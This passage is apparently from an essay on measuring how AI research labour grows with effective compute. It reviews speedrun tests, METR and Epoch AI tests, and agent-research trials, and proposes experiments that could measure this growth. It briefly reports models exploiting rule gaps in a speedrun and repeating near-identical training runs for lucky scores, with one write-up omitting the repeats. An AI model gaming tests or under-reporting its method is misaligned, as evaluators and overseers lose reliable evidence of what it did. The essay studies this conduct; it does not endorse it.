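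The labour response also depends on how much effective compute has grown, which outsiders know little about. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), wrote that public estimates of the training compute behind Claude models have typically been too high. Anthropic used fewer than 10^26 operations to train most of the models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier. Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in capability to better algorithms.

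Overestimating training compute leads to underestimating gains in training efficiency, and vice versa. Suppose a new model has 30 times the effective compute of an old one, judging by what it can do. If outsiders believe the company used five times as much training compute, they infer a sixfold gain in efficiency. If it actually used twice as much, efficiency rose 15-fold. On a logarithmic scale, the 15-fold gain is 1.5 times as large as the sixfold gain. For the same research effort, the return to research would also be 1.5 times as high, and Cunningham and colleagues' threshold would fall from 15 to 10 percent.

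Errors in estimates of training compute distort growth rates only if they change over time. If outsiders overestimated every model's training compute by a factor of three, their growth rates would still be right. Kaplan's statement that the estimates were too high therefore doesn't show by itself that estimates of algorithmic progress were too low, although it gives good reason to suspect that they were.

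Training efficiency also depends on how researchers decide that two models are equally capable. One common measure is pretraining loss, which shows how well a model predicts text after the main training run. In November 2026, OpenAI published the loss of its models since GPT-3.5, and Kaplan responded with Anthropic's curve. But this measure leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems.

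This omission can hide most of the progress. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index, although their losses were almost the same, according to oaoage's Japanese summary of the paper, *Anthropic の研究* (2026). Loss and the index can even rank models in opposite orders. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3, which should make it the better model, but scored 137 against o3's 149.

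The three Sonnet models had the same effective compute when measured by loss. But the last had about 4.7 times as much as the first when measured by the index, if a point on Anthropic's index is worth as much compute as a point on Epoch AI's. If effective compute were measured by loss, researchers would seem to have become more productive while it did not change, and θ would appear to be infinite.

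### Estimating θ from both series

If a company published its research labour and the effective compute of its models, anyone could calculate the labour response by dividing the logarithm of the labour gain by the logarithm of the compute gain. The table gives the result for a range of possible gains. Like Cunningham and colleagues' calibration, it assumes that better algorithms and extra training compute have the same effect.

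| Gain in research labour | Effective compute up 5 times | Up 12 times | Up 30 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 0.43 | 0.28 | 0.20 |
| 4 times | 0.86 | 0.56 | 0.41 |
| 12 times | 1.54 | 1.00 | 0.73 |

Cunningham and colleagues' figures fall in the middle of the table, because 16 points on the index correspond to about 12 times as much effective compute. If the fourfold gain is real, the figures imply a θ of 0.56. This is below the break-even value of 0.72 that Chan and colleagues' averages give without limits on computing power, so progress on fixed hardware would slow down. But the table has values on both sides of 0.72, and no published evidence rules out most of them.

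Some of the uncertainty would matter less if a company used its own records to estimate both r and θ. If its measure of training efficiency consistently exaggerated gains, r would be too high and θ too low, and the errors would cancel in r × θ. Today they don't cancel, because estimates of r mostly use public data from before 2024, while estimates of productivity come from 2025 and 2026.

Published figures on research output would still mix the effect of better models with the effect of running more copies of them. If researchers quadruple their output while the company uses 100 times as much computing power to run AI, some of the gain comes from the extra copies. Readers could separate the two effects only if the company also published how much computing power it uses to run AI for research.

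The result would also describe people working with AI, not AI working alone. People limit total research output as long as they have to do part of the work, so θ could rise once AI can do all of it. Cunningham and colleagues' γ gives a rough idea of how high θ could go. A 1 percent gain in training efficiency raises capability by 6.5 percent, which raises AI labour by 1 to 2 percent if γ is 0.15 to 0.3. That range for θ is above 0.72, but it is based on a few older studies of the trade-off between training compute and running compute, not on observations of research.

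Repeated measurements could show whether θ is rising as AI takes over more of the work. For a cleaner estimate, Cunningham and colleagues propose a randomised trial of how much researchers gain from extra capability. A company could give similar teams the same projects and computing power, but give some an older model and others a newer one, and compare how far each team gets.

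## Tests of whether better models do better research

Surveys and company records mostly describe people and AI working together. To study AI on its own, researchers can give it a research problem, limit its time and computing power, and compare the result with the work of people or other models. If research labour rises with effective compute, newer models should do better on such tests. They clearly do when a computer can score the result, but progress between generations is much harder to see when an expert has to judge it.

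### Problems with a score

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues at Anthropic had AI agents try to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Each kind could be measured, so an agent could propose a training method, try it and see whether the score improved. The agents reduced the bad behaviour, and their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

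Most of the agents' ideas were not new. Of their 1,601 proposals, 74 percent used text that the model being corrected had generated. For sycophancy, 98 percent relied on published forms of self-distillation, in which a model learns from its own output. A company that wants a better model may not care whether the method is original. But the agents benefited from easy scoring, because they could test hundreds of proposals without knowing in advance which ones were good.

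That study mainly compared AI with people, so it shows little about how much a better model adds. Speedruns, which involve training a small neural network to a fixed standard as fast as possible, allow a direct comparison between models. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* tested 18 models on training nanoGPT, a small language model, in 153 runs of up to eight days on eight H200 chips each. Prime Intellect isn't strongly convinced that methods found this way would work for training real models.

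Another speedrun compared Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 with Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 at training an image classifier to 94 percent accuracy on a single chip. *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming* reports that Fable 5 did best and introduced new ideas, while the other two mostly adjusted training schedules. Fable 5 also stood out for exploiting gaps in the rules, so a better score does not always mean better research.

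METR put the best time horizon in March 2025 at about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that by November 2026, public models had reached up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. On coding and optimisation tasks, models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR tested.

METR's pilot, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), is the experiment that comes closest to measuring research labour. METR randomly assigned participants either Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours of active working time to make a fine-tuning script run faster. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what others achieved in eight with Opus 4.6, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

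Random assignment rules out the possibility that better researchers chose the newer model. The comparison also doesn't depend on a scale for research quality, because it measures the time needed to reach the same result. But it covers only one task, and a computer can check success on that task by timing the script.

### Inventing a training method

A script's running time is easy to improve in small steps, but a new training method may need an idea. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes Epoch AI's test of whether models could invent such a method. The models had to match a method that people had recently published but the models had not seen.

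Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026) had developed the human method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO). In ordinary reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, a model learns only from one score per attempt. SDPO also uses written feedback on what went wrong, such as an error message from a failed program.

Epoch AI gave Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours of GPU time each, a strong existing method to beat and no internet access. On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35 percent of SDPO's gain. But its method slowed training, and when Owen and Bye compared scores after similar training times, the figure fell to 15 percent. Even this improvement seems to have come from copying earlier methods. Fable 5 achieved 2 percent, which is effectively no improvement.

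Both models also exploited random variation by repeating nearly identical training runs. The best of ten identical runs will, on average, score about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean by luck alone, which can make a useless method look good. GPT-5.6 Sol's write-up didn't mention the repeats, and Fable 5's mentioned them only in passing. People had to read the models' work to interpret the test's numerical scores.

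Newer models did better, though not necessarily because they were better researchers. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly reimplementing SDPO, which it had probably seen in training. Fable 5.1 probably knew the paper too, but gave up on SDPO after several failed experiments. Neither matched the original result, nor did Fable 5 when Epoch AI gave it the paper's text. The models therefore had trouble carrying out ideas as well as coming up with them.

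Owen and Bye still think that recent models score far better than models from a year earlier would have. This is plausible given the models' progress in engineering, but the test can't show how fast the ability to invent is growing, because the two models that didn't know the answer were from about the same generation and the newer ones knew it.

### Research that an expert has to judge

Much AI research has no score to improve. Someone has to choose a hypothesis, decide what evidence would settle it and notice when an approach has failed. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor et al., 2026) tested whether agents can do this kind of work, using two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet made public. The team gave agents each paper's research question and asked researchers who had written the papers to review the results.

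One paper was about describing and controlling the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when a model that analyses tables is given data unlike its training data. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had $3,000 to spend on the model, further credit for experiments, and five days, which Kirgis and colleagues later extended to six. On a scale from 1 to 6, the reviewers gave the papers a 2 and a 1, both clear rejections.

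The agents handled the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired crashed machines and ran hundreds of experiments, although nine of 11 collaborators surveyed beforehand had expected them to get stuck on errors. Their initial hypotheses were similar to those in the original research, but they rejected their most ambitious ideas after weak tests on small or artificial datasets. One agent planned 42 hours of open-ended exploration but settled on a method after five hours.

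The agents also asked AI reviewers for feedback, and these reviewers found many of the flaws that the human experts later criticised. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, whereas an experienced researcher might have started again.

Each agent finished with more than half of its model budget unspent. In the equations, a larger running budget means more research labour, but these agents didn't use all the labour their budgets could buy. Extra copies might have pursued the ideas the first ones dropped, if something had directed them to. A model with better judgement could have achieved more with the same money.

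A rerun of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol produced nearly all the same failures. This is weak evidence about differences between model generations, since the models came from different companies and used different software to manage their work. The reviewers also knew that AI had written the papers, though blind review can also be inconsistent. NeurIPS once sent the same submissions to two committees, and the results implied that about half the accepted papers would have been rejected on a second review.

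The agents' poor choices may mean that models can't recognise promising research at all. In *TASTE* (2026), Baig, Joren and Benton asked models to choose the better of two AI safety proposals. Over 92 pairs, the best model agreed with experts' labels 60 percent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 percent for people. When Sarah Wang repeated the test in November 2026, two newer models scored near chance, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it.

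With 92 pairs, a model that guesses at random will usually score between 40 and 60 percent. The rerun therefore doesn't show that newer models have worse judgement, and the original 60 percent is not firm evidence that the best older model did better than chance. The test could have missed a modest improvement, but it would probably have detected a rise to the human level.

METR's November tasks also included some that require judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models had to design new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff found useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kinniment and colleagues nevertheless found that models are improving on tasks that are hard to score. When every attempt at a task fails, as with the evaluations, the results can't show whether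 one model came closer than another.

Chan and colleagues cite work in which AI systems sometimes predicted more accurately than experts which research ideas would succeed. Developers can train models for this task on past results, because experiments eventually show whether an idea succeeded. It is harder for models to learn from data whether a proposal is important.

How much this weakness would slow a software intelligence explosion depends on what kind of work improves AI software. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much of the leading companies' progress comes from open-ended research and how much from improving well-defined scores. If most of it comes from improving scores, models already do much of the necessary work well, and their poor judgement may matter less. If progress depends on occasional new ideas, the tests with well-defined scores measure the wrong ability.

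### Why the scores don't reveal θ

The labour response θ compares a percentage gain in research labour with a percentage gain in training efficiency. These tests provide neither percentage.

Besides training efficiency, models from different generations usually differ in size, training data, amount of reinforcement learning and knowledge cutoff. GPT-6 Astra's score on Epoch AI's test is an example of how a later cutoff alone can raise a result. Models may also need different amounts of compute to run, which matters because θ describes the labour that a fixed set of chips supplies.

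The companies don't publish the effective compute of their models either. Cunningham and colleagues list the growth of algorithmic efficiency inside companies among the biggest unknowns that more data could resolve. METR saw some of this information at Anthropic but could not publish it.

The value of θ implied by the 1.8-fold speed-up in METR's pilot depends heavily on the missing effective-compute figure. Suppose the speed-up represents a 1.8-fold gain in labour and comes entirely from training efficiency. Then θ is 0.54 if Fable 5 has three times the effective compute of Opus 4.6, and 0.26 if it has ten times as much.

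How to count the labour is also uncertain. In the Forethought model, a researcher who works 1.8 times as fast is worth about 2.7 ordinary ones. With a threefold gain in effective compute, counting the labour this way raises θ from 0.54 to 0.89. The break-even value from Chan and colleagues' averages, 0.72, lies between the two, so the same experiment could support opposite predictions about an explosion even if everyone agreed on the effective compute.

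Test scores are even harder to convert into labour. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of SDPO's gain. At the Forethought model's median exponents, a team that makes 15 percent as much progress in the same time supplies only about 0.2 percent as much labour, because progress rises slowly with team size. The figure would be 15 percent if progress rose in proportion to labour.

Equal multiples of a time horizon are not equally hard to achieve, even though horizons look more like amounts of work because they are measured in hours. Fithian (2026) found this by reanalysing 228 tasks and 26 AI systems in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. Tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes differ little in difficulty for AI, so going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 minutes is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

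The time horizons are also less certain than their trend. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), another reanalysis, allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. This changed the doubling time by less than 10 percent, but a systematic error as large as the variation between people could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3. METR's trend is good evidence that newer models can do longer tasks, but it doesn't show how many copies of an older model would do the same amount of research as a newer one.

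### A test that could measure θ

An AI company could measure θ by comparing teams of AI systems whose training efficiency it knows. Cunningham and colleagues have proposed a trial that would give human teams different models and measure how much model capability helps people. Estimating what happens after full automation would require a trial in which AI systems do the research alone.

The company would first train a series of models, each with four times the effective compute of the one before. For θ, the gains should come from better training methods, with training compute held constant. The company could use its own methods from successive years and the same data cutoff date for every model. It could also train a second series with the same methods and rising training compute. If effective compute is a single quantity, equal gains in the two series should add equal amounts of labour per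 copy.

Each team would then get the same time, the same chips for running its models and the same allowance for experiments. If a stronger model needs more compute to run, its team can run fewer copies. A model that does the work of six old ones but needs 1.5 times as much compute as one of them provides only four times as much labour on the same chips.

The test problems have to be new to every model. Recently published papers work only until developers train on them, as happened with SDPO. An AI company's own unpublished improvements are a better source, if it keeps them out of the training data. The company would also know how much its human researchers had gained on each problem, and the problems would be the kind of work that an intelligence explosion depends on.

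The test should measure output by how much less compute a new method needs to train a model to a fixed standard. People would repeat the winning method from scratch, to exclude lucky runs like those in Epoch AI's test. They would also try it at a larger scale, because Gundlach and colleagues found that an invention's value can depend heavily on scale. Some problems should need a new idea, not just many small adjustments. A team with a limited allowance for experiments has to choose them well.

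In the last step, the company runs the weaker model in teams of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 copies, then runs one copy of the stronger model on the same problem. The stronger model's value is the number of weaker copies needed to match its gain. The table uses invented results in which each doubling of the team raises the gain by 23 percent, the rate that the Forethought model's median exponents imply. It assumes the two models cost the same to run and the stronger one has four times the training efficiency.

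| Copies of the weaker model | Efficiency gained by the team | θ if one stronger copy gains as much |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0% | 0 |
| 2 | 12.3% | 0.5 |
| 4 | 15.2% | 1 |
| 8 | 18.7% | 1.5 |
| 16 | 23.0% | 2 |

If one copy of the stronger model makes training 15.2 percent more efficient, it is equivalent to four copies of the weaker model. In that case, labour has risen as much as training efficiency, so θ is 1. This method doesn't require a scale of intelligence, and the models can differ in any number of skills. It also measures how much copies interfere with each other's work, which is needed to convert the stronger model's advantage into a number of copies. Trammell proposed studying this interference with growing groups of agents.

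Quite different values of θ produce similar results. The gain is 12.3 percent if θ is 0.5 and 15.2 percent if θ is 1. If the gain typically varied by five percentage points between runs of the same team, the company would need nearly 50 runs of each team to tell these values apart reliably. A larger gap between the models would make the difference clearer, but the company might then need thousands of copies of the weaker model to match one copy of the stronger model.

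A problem with little room for improvement would hide the differences between the best models. If no method could speed up a script by more than 20 percent, for example, those models would all score about the same, and θ would seem to fall as models improved. The company would have to use problems on which even its strongest team was still making progress at the end of the test.

### Experiments on computing power and data

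Even a precise value of θ wouldn't settle whether progress accelerates, because that also depends on the returns to research and the role of experiments. Ho and Whitfill propose experiments on both.

One proposal is to give researchers different computing budgets at random and compare how much each researcher improves AI software. This would measure how much good researchers can do without large experiments, a question Whitfill and Wu could not settle with company records. Another proposal is to test whether algorithms that work in small training runs also work in large ones. If they usually do, AI researchers could make progress with small experiments, and a fixed stock of chips would hold them back less.

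Ho and Whitfill also want to know how much software progress comes from better data. Past studies had to infer this from published models that differ in both data and algorithms, whereas an experiment could change one at a time. If most of it did, they would consider a software intelligence explosion less likely, because AI researchers, however many there were, might have to wait for new data.

These proposals would be more informative if combined with the test of θ. A company could give its weaker and stronger models both small and large experiment budgets. Better judgement might help most when experiments are scarce, because a good researcher wastes fewer of them. But a stronger model might also have ideas that only large experiments can test, which would shrink its advantage on a small budget. The standard equations allow for neither possibility, since they use the same θ however much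 computing power is available.

Ho and Whitfill don't expect experiments to resolve the whole debate. Testing an algorithm at the scale of the largest models requires enough computing power to train one, so very few organisations could do it. The test of θ is also limited to companies with several capable models of known effective compute. Chan and colleagues propose that policymakers consider requiring companies to report related data, including gains in algorithmic efficiency and how they divide their spending between people, experiments and running AI researchers.

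### What the results would mean

The standard assumption would pass the test if every fourfold gain in training efficiency were worth about the same number of copies on many kinds of research problem. Even then, that number could be too small for an explosion. With Chan and colleagues' averages, progress on fixed hardware accelerates if the number is above 2.7. This threshold rises to about 7 if labour counts for only half of research input, and to about 20 if it counts for a third.

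If the first fourfold gain were worth four copies, the second three and the third two, the link would be flattening, with θ values of 1, 0.79 and 0.5. Without limits on experiments, progress would accelerate over the first two steps and slow down by the third. If each step were instead worth more copies than the last, forecasts based on today's models would be too low. Either pattern would have to appear on problems of different difficulty, since a single problem could run out of improvements.

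A third possibility is that no single number describes how a gain in effective compute translates into extra copies. A fourfold gain might be worth 16 copies for speeding up code but only 1.5 for inventing a training method, so θ would be 2 for the first task and 0.29 for the second. The company's overall labour response would depend on its mix of work, and would fall as the code approached its limits and more of the remaining progress required inventions. The gap between scored and judged tasks in existing tests makes this result quite likely, although none of those tests measured how many copies a gain was worth.

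The two series of models could also give different results. If a fourfold gain were equivalent to two copies when it came from better methods, but eight when it came from more training compute, models with the same effective compute would supply different amounts of labour. Modellers would then need a separate response for each kind of gain, and only the response to better methods would matter for an explosion on fixed hardware.

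Finally, one copy of the stronger model might outperform any number of copies of the weaker one. Suppose teams of the weaker model never gain more than 15 percent, whether they have 16 members or 16,000, while one copy of the stronger model gains 25 percent. This would confirm Tadepalli's objection that some differences in ability can't be made up with numbers. It would undercut the equation labour = k × A^θ, but it wouldn't make an explosion less likely, because the stronger model would have done something that no amount of the weaker model's labour could do.
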